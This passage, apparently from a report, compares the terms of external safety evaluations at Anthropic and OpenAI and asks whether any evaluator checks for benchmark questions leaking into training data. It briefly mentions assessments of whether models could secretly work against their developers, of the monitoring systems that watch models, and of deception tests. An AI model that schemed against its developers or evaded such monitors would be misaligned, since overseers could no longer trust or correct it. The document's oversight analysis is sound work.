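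METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

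METR's reviewers had weaker formal rights in an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report, so they had much less confidential material to reveal. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's independence.

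### Four assessors at OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes most of their assignments, and Transluce describes its own:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results |
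| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models | Checkpoints, records from training and evaluation, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected tests, transcripts of earlier runs, unedited reasoning |

Transluce's assessors have less freedom at OpenAI than METR has at Anthropic. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI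 Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may say so.

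In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and critics complained that these terms fell short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's reply that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

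These limits would also make it harder to search for leaked tests, because informal copies of logs are more likely to come up in conversations or messages than in the files a company chooses to provide.

### Whether anyone is looking for leaked tests

None of the four published assignments at OpenAI includes checking whether benchmark questions entered the training data, or whether the company kept questions that evaluators sent through its API. METR's published work at Anthropic concerns risk and the pace of research. Any of these evaluators may come across a leak, and Apollo can see some of the relevant training data, but nobody has announced that finding leaks is part of the evaluators' job.

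Transluce comes closest to checking whether a model has trained on test questions, because its assignment is to examine whether OpenAI's internal tests measure what they should. Training on those tests would seriously undermine them. But they are OpenAI's own tests of behavior such as deception, so a clean result would not show whether a model had trained on questions from FrontierMath or ARC-AGI.

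METR's report on Anthropic touches on the related problem of format training. METR estimated that benchmark progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 based on Anthropic's models alone, and by a factor of 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggested Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR couldn't settle this in eleven weeks inside one company, because the answer also depends on how the other companies train their models.

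### How much assurance a score needs

AVERI's *Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors examine a company's systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if it tries to deceive them. Readers can use an audit's level to judge how much confidence the audit deserves.

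By that description, the work at Anthropic and OpenAI is nearer the bottom of the scale, because the evaluators have months at most and depend on the companies for data, equipment or both.

That may be enough to find accidental training on a test. A company that doesn't know a customer's test is in its training data has no reason to hide the dataset that contains it. An auditor with a list of hashes and a few days' access to the later training data could find exact copies and publish the number of matches without revealing anything useful to a competitor. Catching a company that had deliberately reworded the questions and removed the records would take an audit close to the highest level.

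The simpler search would fit within the existing programs if a benchmark maker supplied the hashes and a developer agreed. Transluce has promised to publish which access requests OpenAI approves and declines, so if Transluce asked to run such a search, the public would learn OpenAI's answer.
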